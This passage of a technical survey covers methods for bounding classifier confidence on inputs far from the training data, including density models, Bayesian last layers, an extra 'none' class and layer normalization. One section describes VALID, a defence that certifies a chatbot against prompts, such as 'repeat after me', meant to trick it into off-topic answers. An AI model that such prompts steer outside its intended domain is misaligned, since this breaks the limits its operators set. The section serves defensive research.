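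The upper limit isn't proven either. The penalty only encourages it during training, and Bui and Liu say they cannot verify whether the finished network is 1-Lipschitz (has a stretching factor of at most 1). Their best upper bound on this factor was about 2.8 million, compared with 4.5 million without the penalty, though the true factor may be far smaller.

### Feature collapse

*Feature collapse* occurs when a network gives distinct inputs the same features. Ordinary training encourages it because the training objective doesn't require a classifier to preserve differences that don't help separate its classes. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates this with a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a mouse. The features of the mouse and a cat are far apart in the middle layers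 but nearly the same by the last hidden layer, and the network classifies the mouse as a cat with high confidence.

Their remedy is to fit the density to features from an earlier layer. They look for a layer where features still vary within a class, but where choosing the class whose average features are nearest already classifies well. This works with existing networks, without retraining the layers that compute the features.

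A more common remedy is *spectral normalization*, which rescales each weight matrix to limit how much it can stretch any vector. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says this prevents collapse by setting each layer's stretching factor to 1. An upper limit alone cannot prevent collapse, since a matrix of zeros satisfies it but maps every vector to zero. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also uses spectral normalization, but justifies the upper limit as a way to stop meaningless changes in the input from having large effects.

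*Residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output, can set a lower limit on the distance between two inputs after the block. If a block computes $x+h(x)$, where $h$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c<1$, then by the triangle inequality two inputs at distance $D$ stay at least $(1-c)D$ apart. If $c=1$, the lower limit is zero, and $h(x)=-x$ collapses every input to a single point. With $c=0.9$, ten blocks in a row guarantee only one ten-billionth of the original distance. The argument also fails at any layer that reduces the number of dimensions.

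*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) applied a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training inputs, to learned features. When the training points formed two crescent-shaped clusters, uncertainty far from them stayed low with features from an ordinary network but rose with features from a spectrally normalized residual network.

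### A separate alarm

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) use a simple density model. They train a residual network with spectral normalization, then fit one Gaussian to the features of each class by computing the mean and covariance. The density at a new input is the sum of these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is.

DDU does not change the softmax, so an input far from the training data can still get 99.9% confidence. A system that checks the density first would reject that input, because a low density means that the prediction is untrustworthy. The softmax probabilities should be used only when the density is high. Using both values separates unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, which a single confidence value does not distinguish. Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that the mixture that best describes the features need not give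 the best class probabilities, which is a reason to use separate models for density and classification.

Their main text contains no theorem about distance. Such a theorem is easy to prove in feature space if every Gaussian has a finite width in every direction, because the features whose density exceeds a given threshold then lie in a bounded region. Feature collapse is again an obstacle to extending the theorem to inputs.

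With a network trained on CIFAR-10, DDU's density distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 91.3%, and from house numbers with an AUC of 97.9%. The uncertainty of an ordinary softmax had AUCs of 89.4% and 94.4%. CCU did better on both, but it used a different network and millions of unrelated training images, while DDU uses none. DDU's performance depends heavily on the network's features. On ImageNet-O, a deliberately hard set of unfamiliar pictures, its AUC was 63.2% with a wide residual network but only 51.7%, barely better than chance, with VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

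### Evidence that fades with distance

The Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) of Charpentier and colleagues treats the density as an amount of evidence. The network acts as if it had seen $n(x)$ examples like the input, where $n(x)$ is the density of its features times a constant. It combines them with a fixed prior, which for $K$ classes counts as $K$ imaginary examples spread evenly over the classes. (An earlier version, PostNet, fits a separate density for each class.) The resulting probabilities are

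$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{n(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+1}{n(x)+K}$$

This is the CCU formula with $n$ in place of the density ratio and $K$ in place of $\lambda$. In CCU's terms, NatPN assumes that unrelated inputs are spread uniformly over feature space. As in CCU, large logits cannot cancel a low density.

NatPN also has a theorem for inputs as well as features, which shows that the prediction becomes uniform far out along almost every ray $tx$. If the feature extractor is a ReLU network, the ray eventually stays in one region, where the features are $tVx+a$. Charpentier and colleagues assume that the rows of $V$ are linearly independent in every region. $Vx$ is then zero only for a set of directions with zero volume, so the features go to infinity along almost every ray. They also assume that the density has bounded derivatives. A density that kept returning to some fixed height would then need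 infinitely many bumps of at least a certain volume, which is impossible because its total volume is 1. The density therefore goes to zero, and so does the evidence, which makes the prediction uniform.

The condition on $V$ is stronger than necessary, since one nonzero row in each region is enough. Even this weaker condition can fail, as in the earlier two-class network, where both hidden units were off for every negative input. The guarantee is asymptotic, like ProoD's, and for the same reason it gives no single distance that works for every ray.

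In the experiments, how well NatPN detected unfamiliar inputs depended on where they lay. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, NatPN's evidence separated test images from images with pixel values outside the usual 0 to 1 range with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.9%. A network using dropout, which averages predictions over random deletions of units, scored 49.7%. But on photographed house numbers, which lie within the valid range, NatPN scored 77.8%, below an ensemble's 82.5%.

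### Keeping a language model on topic

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) apply a ratio of two models to text. They worry that a user could trick a chatbot meant for, say, health questions into helping with tax fraud. To prevent this, they want to guarantee that no prompt makes a given off-topic answer likely.

Their method, VALID, combines a large language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ trained only on text from the intended domain. $L(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the large model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, while $G(y)$ is the probability of $y$ under the guide, which never sees the prompt. The large model proposes an answer of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system returns it only if

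$$L(y\mid x)\ \le\ 2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

where $k$ sets how strict the test is. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then the system abstains.

The proof is short. If an answer fails the test for a given prompt, the system never returns it. If it passes, the large model proposes it with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$ on each try. Adding up the $T$ tries gives, for the combined system $M$ and every possible prompt,

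$$M(y\mid x)\ \le\ T\,2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

For example, let $k=2$ and $T=1$, and take a 20-token off-topic answer to which the guide gives a probability of 0.01 per token. The limit is $(4\times0.01)^{20}$, or about $10^{-28}$. A prompt such as "repeat after me" might make the large model almost certain to produce the answer, but then the answer fails the test. It passes only if the attacker's prompt makes the large model unlikely enough to produce it.

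This differs from confidence falling to $1/K$. The limit applies to the probability of one particular answer, and the system abstains instead of spreading its probability evenly, which would produce gibberish for text. The limit also doesn't depend on a distance between inputs. VALID evaluates the guide on the output, so it avoids having to decide which prompts are far from the training data. It remains unproven that the guide gives a low probability to every unwanted answer, though Emde and colleagues check this on samples.

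In the medical experiment, the large model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. The unwanted answers came from questions on other topics. When $k$ was set to reject 10% of legitimate answers, 95% of the unwanted ones had a limit below $10^{-10}$. Requiring a limit of $10^{-5}$ for every unwanted answer in the test set lowered the score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%, and requiring $10^{-10}$ lowered it to 47.7%.

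A small limit on the probability of each answer does not make off-topic answers rare overall. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a system that handles ten requests per second and may return an answer from an unwanted set once a year. This limit works for a single answer, but a set of 1,000 such answers could together appear hundreds of times a year. Adding the limits for all unwanted answers of length $N$ gives $T\,2^{kN}$ times the total probability that the guide assigns to them. With $k=2$ and 20 tokens, this sum is below 1 only if that total probability is less than one in a trillion.

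The guide doesn't use the prompt, which also has a drawback. A tax chatbot may properly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a return, but Emde and colleagues point out that it might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

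## Low confidence at a distance without a density model

Density models fit pixels poorly, and guarantees about features need not carry over to inputs. A classifier can also lose confidence far from its training data without a density model. The table compares a plain ReLU network and CCU with four ways of preventing certainty far from the data. It shows how each behaves as an input moves outward along a ray.

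| Construction | Limit along a ray | Stated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | One class reaches 100% | – |
| Bayesian last layer | Confidence levels off below 100% | No |
| Infinite-feature extension | Confidence falls to $1/K$ | No |
| PreLoad | An extra "none" class reaches 100% | No |
| Layer normalization | Confidence stays below 100% | No |
| CCU | Confidence falls to $1/K$ | Yes |

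Far from the training data, the confidence of the infinite-feature extension approaches $1/K$, as CCU's does, so a density model isn't necessary for this limit. The paper that introduced the extension doesn't state a distance at which confidence is low, but one can be derived from its formulas.

### Uncertain weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep a trained network but represent uncertainty in its last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution, and average the predictions over it. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights and is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss. This is called a Laplace approximation, and it requires no retraining.

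With two classes, one logit is enough, and its sign determines the class. Let $\phi$ be the features of an input, $\mu$ the average weight vector and $S$ the covariance matrix of the weights. The logit then has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top S\phi$. Averaging over it gives approximately

$$\text{confidence}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}},\qquad z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top S\phi}}$$

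Far out along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to the distance $t$. The logit's mean and standard deviation both grow like $t$, so $z$ approaches a constant. For example, suppose the only feature equals $t$, and its weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Then $z$ approaches 1.60 and confidence levels off at 83.1%.

Far from the data, almost every weight vector gives a prediction close to certainty, so the limit of the average confidence is the share of weight vectors that favour the winning class. In the example, 84.1% of the weights are positive, and the approximation gives nearly the same number. The ensemble described earlier levels off at 60% for the same reason.

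The theorem covers only two classes, but the voting argument works for any number. If the Gaussian has some width in every direction, each class scores highest under some of the weight vectors, so confidence in any one class can't reach 100%.

The limit can still be very close to 100%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that in the limit

$$|z|\ \le\ \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v_{\min}}}$$

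where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The same inequality holds at every input, including the training data, because $\phi^\top S\phi$ is at least $v_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$. A classifier that is 99% confident on even one legitimate input therefore has a ceiling of at least 99%. If the network has no biases, confidence can only rise as an input grows along a ray.

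In experiments, confidence was often much lower than this ceiling. Kristiadi and colleagues tested two-class classifiers for pairs of easily confused classes on uniform noise multiplied by 100. For the CIFAR-10 pair, mean confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the two-class minimum of 50%. But confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The prior variance of the weights controls both, and they chose it partly to lower confidence on noise.

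With all ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, mean confidence was 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but 99.9% for MNIST digits. Treating the weights of every layer as uncertain lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but that version took 151 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 seconds for the plain network.

### Noise that outgrows the logits

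Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of features. To correct it, they add random noise to each logit, with a variance that grows like $t^3$.

The noise comes from an imaginary layer of infinitely many ReLUs with random weights. For a single input $x>0$, the ReLUs switch on at evenly spaced points $c$ from 0 outward. One that switches on at $c$ has the value $x-c$ and contributes variance in proportion to $(x-c)^2$. Moving outward therefore makes each active ReLU larger and also switches on new ones. The total variance is

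$$\tau^2\int_0^x(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\tau^2x^3}{3}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the noise. A mirror-image set covers negative inputs. For an input with $N$ values, the variance is the average over all of them, $k(x)=\frac{\tau^2}{3N}\sum_i|x_i|^3$.

The data lie near the origin, where this variance is tiny, so the noise hardly affects predictions there. Adding the noise to a trained network does not change the average logits.

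The next table continues the example in which the mean logit is $t$, with an additional variance of $0.01t^3$.

| Distance $t$ | Plain network | Uncertain weight | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 83.1% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 83.1% | 54.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 83.1% | 50.4% |

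Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence tends to $1/K$ along every ray, for any number of classes. Their proof approximates both the network and the averaging step, but the limit does not depend on these approximations. For any fixed weights, the logits grow at most like $t$, while the noise grows like $t^{1.5}$. Far enough out, the noise alone determines which class has the largest logit, and each class does equally often.

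In practice, a computer averages over a limited number of random draws. With 100 draws and ten classes, the class that wins most often would typically win about 15% of them, so the computed confidence would stop falling there.

A distance guarantee follows if the logits cannot grow too fast. Suppose no mean logit exceeds $A+B\lVert x\rVert$ in absolute value. Suitable values of $A$ and $B$ follow from the network's weights and biases. For a given length $\lVert x\rVert$, the noise is weakest when all the input values are equally large, which gives $k(x)\ge\tau^2\lVert x\rVert^3/(3N^{3/2})$. With the same approximations as in the proof, confidence is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ whenever

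$$\frac{2\,(A+B\lVert x\rVert)}{\sqrt{\pi\,\tau^2\lVert x\rVert^3/(24N^{3/2})}}\ \le\ \ln(1+\varepsilon)$$

The left side eventually falls below any positive number, so a single distance works for all directions. This distance is much easier to compute than ProoD's.

But the left side falls only like $1/\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert}$. In the table's example, confidence falls to 55% at a distance of about 6,200 and to 50.5% at about 640,000. Cutting the excess over the minimum confidence to a tenth takes 100 times the distance. The same cut barely moves CCU's threshold because Gaussian densities fall so quickly.

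The slow decline is a particular problem for images because their pixel values are bounded. Doubling an image's distance from the origin lowers the left side by a factor of only about 1.4 to 2.8, so noise strong enough to guarantee low confidence at the limits of the pixel range would also overwhelm the logits of many ordinary photographs.

Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add the same kind of noise at the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image can be farther from the training images than it is in pixels. They measured the share of OOD images that a classifier accepts at a threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate images, averaged over five OOD datasets. For MNIST, adding the noise to a Bayesian last layer lowered this share from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, it lowered the share only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the noise strength on images of blurred noise lowered the CIFAR-10 share to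 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration.

### A class for "none of these"

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, use neither random weights nor a density model. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are linear in the features $\phi_j$, but the extra one is quadratic:

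$$f_{\text{none}}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x)^2+b_{\text{none}},\qquad w_j>0$$

As the features become large, the squared terms outgrow the linear ones. For example, with a single feature $\phi$, let the two ordinary logits be $\phi$ and 0, and let the extra class's logit be $0.05\phi^2-5$. At $\phi=20$, the first class still has a probability of 99.3%. The extra class overtakes it at $\phi=24.1$, and at $\phi=30$ the extra class's probability is over 99.99%.

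PreLoad has two theorems of very different strength. One applies to any network and shows that no ordinary class can approach 100% as an input moves off to infinity. Completing the square gives an explicit ceiling. If $u_j$ are the weights of an ordinary class and $b$ is its bias, its lead over the extra class is at most

$$M=\sum_j\frac{u_j^2}{4w_j}+b-b_{\text{none}}$$

and its probability is at most $1/(1+e^{-M})$. In the example, $M$ is 10 and the ceiling is 99.995%. As with the Bayesian last layer, the ceiling holds everywhere, so it can't be low unless confidence on legitimate inputs is low too.

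The stronger theorem shows that, along almost every ray, a ReLU network's probability for the extra class tends to 100% and its probabilities for the ordinary classes tend to zero. Rashid and colleagues assume that no two features have identical coefficients in any region. This assumption often fails when the features are ReLU outputs, because any two that are switched off both have coefficients of zero, but the conclusion still holds unless all the features stop growing along the ray.

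If a system drops the extra class and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100%, it gets back the ordinary softmax and its overconfidence. Dividing the extra class's probability evenly among the $K$ ordinary classes works better, because confidence then falls to $1/K$ far from the training data. This gives ProoD's formula, with the combined probability of the ordinary classes in place of the detector's output.

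For this version, one can also compute a distance in feature space. Let $U$ be the greatest length of any ordinary class's weight vector, $w$ the smallest $w_j$, and $\beta$ the largest value of $b-b_{\text{none}}$. Confidence is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ whenever

$$\lVert\phi\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{U+\sqrt{U^2+4w\left(\beta+\ln\frac{K(K-1)}{\varepsilon}\right)}}{2w}$$

In the example, confidence is at most 55% once the feature exceeds 26.1. This threshold is a distance from zero, whereas Density-Softmax and similar methods compare features with those of the training data. The difference matters because Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have unusually small features, which make the extra logit smaller. PreLoad must therefore learn to recognize such images from examples, and Rashid and colleagues train it on 300,000 unrelated images.

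They tested the networks on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise images moved 10,000 units in a random direction. They also used six more realistic test sets, although two are noise. The table gives the share of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10: multiplied noise | CIFAR-10: random direction | CIFAR-10: six test sets | CIFAR-100: six test sets |
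|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | 99.7% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| DDU | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Linear "none" class | 20% | 40% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The linear "none" class has an ordinary logit without squares. Its results far from the data have very large error bars, consistent with a network that rejects every distant input in some training runs and accepts every one in others. The squares remove this variation between runs. On the six other test sets, the linear class performs about as well as PreLoad, so PreLoad's good results there come from the extra class and the unrelated training images.

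Rashid and colleagues argue that modelling the data is harder than classifying them. They also object that methods such as DDU assume Gaussian features, need an additional fitting step, and perform poorly on realistic inputs. CCU's results on photographs are consistent with the argument that modelling is harder. The experiments are weaker evidence against density models, because DDU had no unrelated images to learn from and CCU was not tested.

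### Bounded logits and transformers

Rashid and colleagues also remark that networks with layer normalization do not approach certainty far from the data. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a layer's $d$ numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. The result always has length $\sqrt d$, however large the input was. (Batch normalization offers no such protection, because after training it rescales by fixed numbers computed from the training data.)

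In a transformer, the last normalization usually comes just before the logits. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) writes the logits of a language model as $W\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$, where $h$ is the final hidden state, LN is the normalization and $W$ is a matrix with one row per possible token. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift that many normalization layers include, two logits can differ by at most

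$$\Gamma=\sqrt d\ \max_{i,j}\lVert W_i-W_j\rVert$$

For $K$ classes, confidence is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\Gamma}}$$

This ceiling can be very high. With ten classes and a largest gap of 10, it is 99.96%. Lowering it to 11% would require a largest gap of 0.106, but a classifier needs a gap of at least 6.8 to be 99% confident on even one legitimate input. Bounded logits therefore prevent confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data, but they don't make it low.

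Confidence does not have to decline with distance either. If the first layer has no biases and a normalization follows it, multiplying the input by 1,000 does not change the network's output, because the normalization divides the factor out. If such a network is 99% confident about a photograph of a dog, it is also 99% confident when every pixel value is multiplied by the same positive number.

The position of the normalization also matters, because a transformer's residual connections can carry a large input past a normalization layer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that in a common design that normalizes only the input to each block, the final hidden states can differ without limit when the inputs change. Normalizing each block's output as well limits these differences. The logits stay bounded in either design if a final normalization comes right before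 them.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* gives a limit on the size of the outputs of infinitely wide networks after training. The limit applies to the average prediction over random starting weights, and it can be large because it includes the number of training examples as a factor. The paper also shows that training data alone cannot set a limit, because some networks with normalization that fit the data equally well can have arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

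Its experiments test networks that predict numbers, a task for which bounded outputs can be useful. Networks trained on small proteins explained 50% of the variation in a structural measurement of larger proteins when they used layer normalization, and 31% when they didn't. In one-dimensional tests, the outputs of normalized networks quickly levelled off outside the training range. If a classifier's logits levelled off in the same way, it would keep roughly the confidence it had at the edge of the data.

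Normalization can still help lower a transformer's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from the language model GPT-2 Medium with some further training. The average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the possible next tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error rose. A few "confidence neurons", which affect all logits about equally, may be part of the explanation. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax, but with normalization, a large contribution from such a neuron shrinks the rest of the hidden state, which narrows the gaps between the logits. In the model without normalization, these neurons had no effect on confidence.

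This behaviour is learned on ordinary text and is not guaranteed on unfamiliar inputs. The limit at infinity is of little use for language models because their tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Images are bounded too, and vision transformers normally include layer normalization, but Gupta and colleagues still fooled one with nearly black images.

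## Whether low density means unfamiliar, and whether uniform is the right answer

The case for lowering confidence wherever the in-distribution density is low depends on three premises: unfamiliar inputs have low density under the in-distribution, the model's density is close to the true one, and an even split over the classes is the right prediction for such inputs. None of these holds in general. CCU's theorem remains true even when all three fail, but its usefulness is then less clear.

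### Foreign images with high density

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, that difference makes the density of a typical house number about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, even though Glow was not trained on house numbers.

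A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits (1.833 against 2.958; lower values mean higher density). The CIFAR-10 flow assigned its highest density to images of a single colour (0.589). Two other kinds of deep density model showed the same effect, and averaging five flows did not help. The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

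Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. A Gaussian example shows how less variation can lead to higher density. Suppose the training images follow a Gaussian of width 1 in 3,072 dimensions, which the model has learned exactly, and the foreign images follow one with the same centre and a width of 0.9. A typical foreign image is 49.9 from the centre and a typical training image 55.4, so the foreign image has a density about $10^{127}$ times higher. The two groups are still easy to tell apart by their distance from the centre, which varies by only about 0.7 within each group.

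The density model in this example is perfect, so the premise that unfamiliar inputs have low density must be wrong. It is harder to say how much of Glow's behaviour has the same cause and how much comes from a poor fit. For flows that change all volumes by the same factor, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation that predicts the higher density of house numbers whatever the flow's parameters, which is evidence against bad training as the cause. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, also raised their density.

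The problem is still open for images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes it as a limit on the reliability of density scores and lists several attempted repairs, including ratios of two densities and corrections for an image's complexity. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored training images, so that familiar images again receive higher density than unfamiliar ones. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows mostly detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones, so a better density model can be a worse detector. The problem seems less common in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) takes that observation as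 its starting point.

The Gaussian mixtures in CCU control densities far from the data, but this does not help against images that lie inside the training distribution. With an out-distribution Gaussian of width 2, the foreign images in the example have an even higher density ratio than the training images, so CCU leaves the network's confidence unchanged.

### Density depends on the coordinates

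A density also depends on how one describes the input. If $z=f(x)$ is another description of the same thing, then

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|J(x)|}$$

where $|J(x)|$ is the factor by which $f$ expands volumes near $x$. Stretching a region spreads its probability more thinly and lowers the density there.

Suppose the logarithm of people's incomes follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, where income is measured in multiples of the median. The table compares someone who earns the median with someone who earns a fifth of it.

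| Income | Density by log income | Density by income | Density by rank in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.109 | 0.546 | 1 |

The poorer person is more unusual if the model uses log incomes, and less unusual if it uses incomes. If it uses ranks scaled from 0 to 1, everyone has the same density, so no one is more unusual than anyone else.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which each input's density equals its score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary and an anomalous input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that, at least with unlimited data, whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on the choice of coordinates,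 and that density-based methods break this rule.

Pixel values depend on how a camera responds to light and how software compresses and shrinks the picture. Nobody made those choices with density models in mind, which weakens the argument that pixel values are the natural coordinates for images. Le Lan and Dinh also built an example from single pixels, where almost all are nearly black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they have the same density as the black ones, because the black ones spread over a thousand times as much colour space. A density test flags a particular dark grey instead of white.

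### What a ratio repairs

A change of coordinates divides the in-distribution and out-distribution densities by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)/|J(x)|}{p_{\text{out}}(x)/|J(x)|}=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The ratio can also distinguish training images from foreign images that sit inside the training distribution, if the out-distribution is right. In the Gaussian example, using the true width of 0.9 for the foreign images gives a ratio of about $10^{16}$ for a typical training image and $10^{-14}$ for a typical foreign one. CCU could not learn this width with one Gaussian per source because, to secure low confidence far from the training data, it forces the out-distribution Gaussian to be at least twice as wide as the other.

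The cancellation applies to the true densities, or to two fitted models converted together. It does not apply if one changes coordinates before fitting Gaussian mixtures, since a Gaussian fitted to incomes implies a different distribution of incomes from a Gaussian fitted to log incomes. CCU's distances also depend on the choice of coordinates. Whitening largely corrects for linear changes, such as new units, but not for taking logarithms.

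The ratio also needs an out-distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. They still prefer the ratio to using density alone, which implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread uniformly in whatever coordinates the data happen to have.

### A limit that ignores the fit

None of this can invalidate CCU's distance guarantee. Meinke and Hein's theorem concerns the densities their model computes, and its proof doesn't require them to resemble the true densities. Putting the Gaussians in the wrong places changes the threshold, but confidence still approaches $1/K$ far from the training data.

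The drawback is that the theorem doesn't specify where confidence should fall. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane that follow a Gaussian of width 1, there are ten classes, and $\lambda=1$. The table shows three in-distribution models with the right centre, each paired with an out-distribution Gaussian twice as wide.

| Width in the model | Confidence is at most 11% beyond | Legitimate inputs beyond that distance |
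|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 92% |
| 1 | 3.96 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 19.8 | practically none |

All three classifiers have a valid guarantee. The narrow one has low confidence on nearly all of its own data. The wide one can be 52% confident at a distance of 10, where there are no data. Maximum likelihood would pick a width close to 1, so in practice the fit puts the boundary in a sensible place, but nobody has proved anything about where the fit puts it.

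Any guarantee that covered unfamiliar inputs inside CCU's threshold would have to assume something about where unfamiliar inputs come from. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for every detector and every in-distribution, there is some out-distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. One example is an out-distribution made up entirely of inputs that the detector accepts. The detector then misses every unfamiliar input, so if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, it is right at most half the time. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a more general version for sufficiently rich families of distributions. CCU's theorem is compatible with these results because it guarantees nothing about unfamiliar inputs inside its threshold.

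### Several methods, one ratio

Training on unrelated images supplies such an assumption, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2022 that several methods that do this ideally rank inputs by the same density ratio, $q$. A detector trained to distinguish the training data from the unrelated images should ideally output $p(\text{in}\mid x)=q/(q+\lambda)$, the weight that CCU puts on the network. This weight increases with $q$, so it ranks inputs in the same order as $q$ for any $\lambda$. A classifier with an extra "none of these" class should ideally give that class a probability of $1-p(\text{in}\mid x)$. Energy-based detection scores an input by the sum of its exponentiated logits, and its ideal score also ranks inputs by $q$.

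Outlier exposure differs slightly because its ideal solution is CCU's blend, which also depends on the class probabilities. An input therefore scores high only if it fits the in-distribution and clearly belongs to one class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained these methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network for each and OpenImages as the unrelated images. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate ones.

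| Method | Mean of seven test sets | CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 53.0% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Extra class, ranked by its probability | 18.8% | 72.0% |
| Extra class, ranked by the top ordinary class | 16.5% | 55.2% |
| Detector alone | 19.6% | 77.5% |
| Detector times classifier | 16.0% | 58.8% |

On average, the methods trained with unrelated images perform similarly and far better than the plain network, which fits the theory. On CIFAR-100, however, the two scores that use only the ratio do worse than a network trained without unrelated images. These scores estimate the ratio relative to OpenImages, which differs from CIFAR-100. Both CIFAR sets come from the same older collection, so a detector that learned to recognize that collection's style would accept both. Including the classifier's confidence makes the score less dependent on the choice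 of unrelated images.

### The worst-case argument for a uniform guess

Suppose a system has correctly recognized an input as unfamiliar. Meinke and Hein use a uniform prediction because unrelated inputs have nothing to do with the classes. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger reason, that a uniform prediction minimizes the worst-case loss.

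The argument is easiest with the Brier score. This takes the difference between each class's predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them up. A certain and correct prediction scores 0, and a certain and wrong one scores 2. If the true class probabilities at an input are $t_1,\dots,t_K$, the expected score of a prediction $p$ is

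$$\sum_k p_k^2-2\sum_k p_k t_k+1$$

Nothing is known about the true probabilities, so assume the worst. They affect only the middle term, and the score is highest when the true class is always the one to which $p$ gives the lowest probability. The worst expected score is therefore

$$\sum_k p_k^2-2\min_k p_k+1$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at least $1/K$ and the smallest of them is at most $1/K$. The worst-case score of any prediction is therefore at least $1-1/K$, and only the uniform prediction has a worst case that low. With three classes, the uniform prediction scores 0.67 whichever class is correct. A prediction of 70%, 20% and 10% scores 1.34 if the third class is always the correct one.

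Liu and colleagues prove the same for a family of scores that includes the logarithmic one. A uniform prediction minimizes the Brier score even when none of the classes is right, as when an animal classifier is shown a car. In that case we can count every outcome as 0, and the score becomes $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal.

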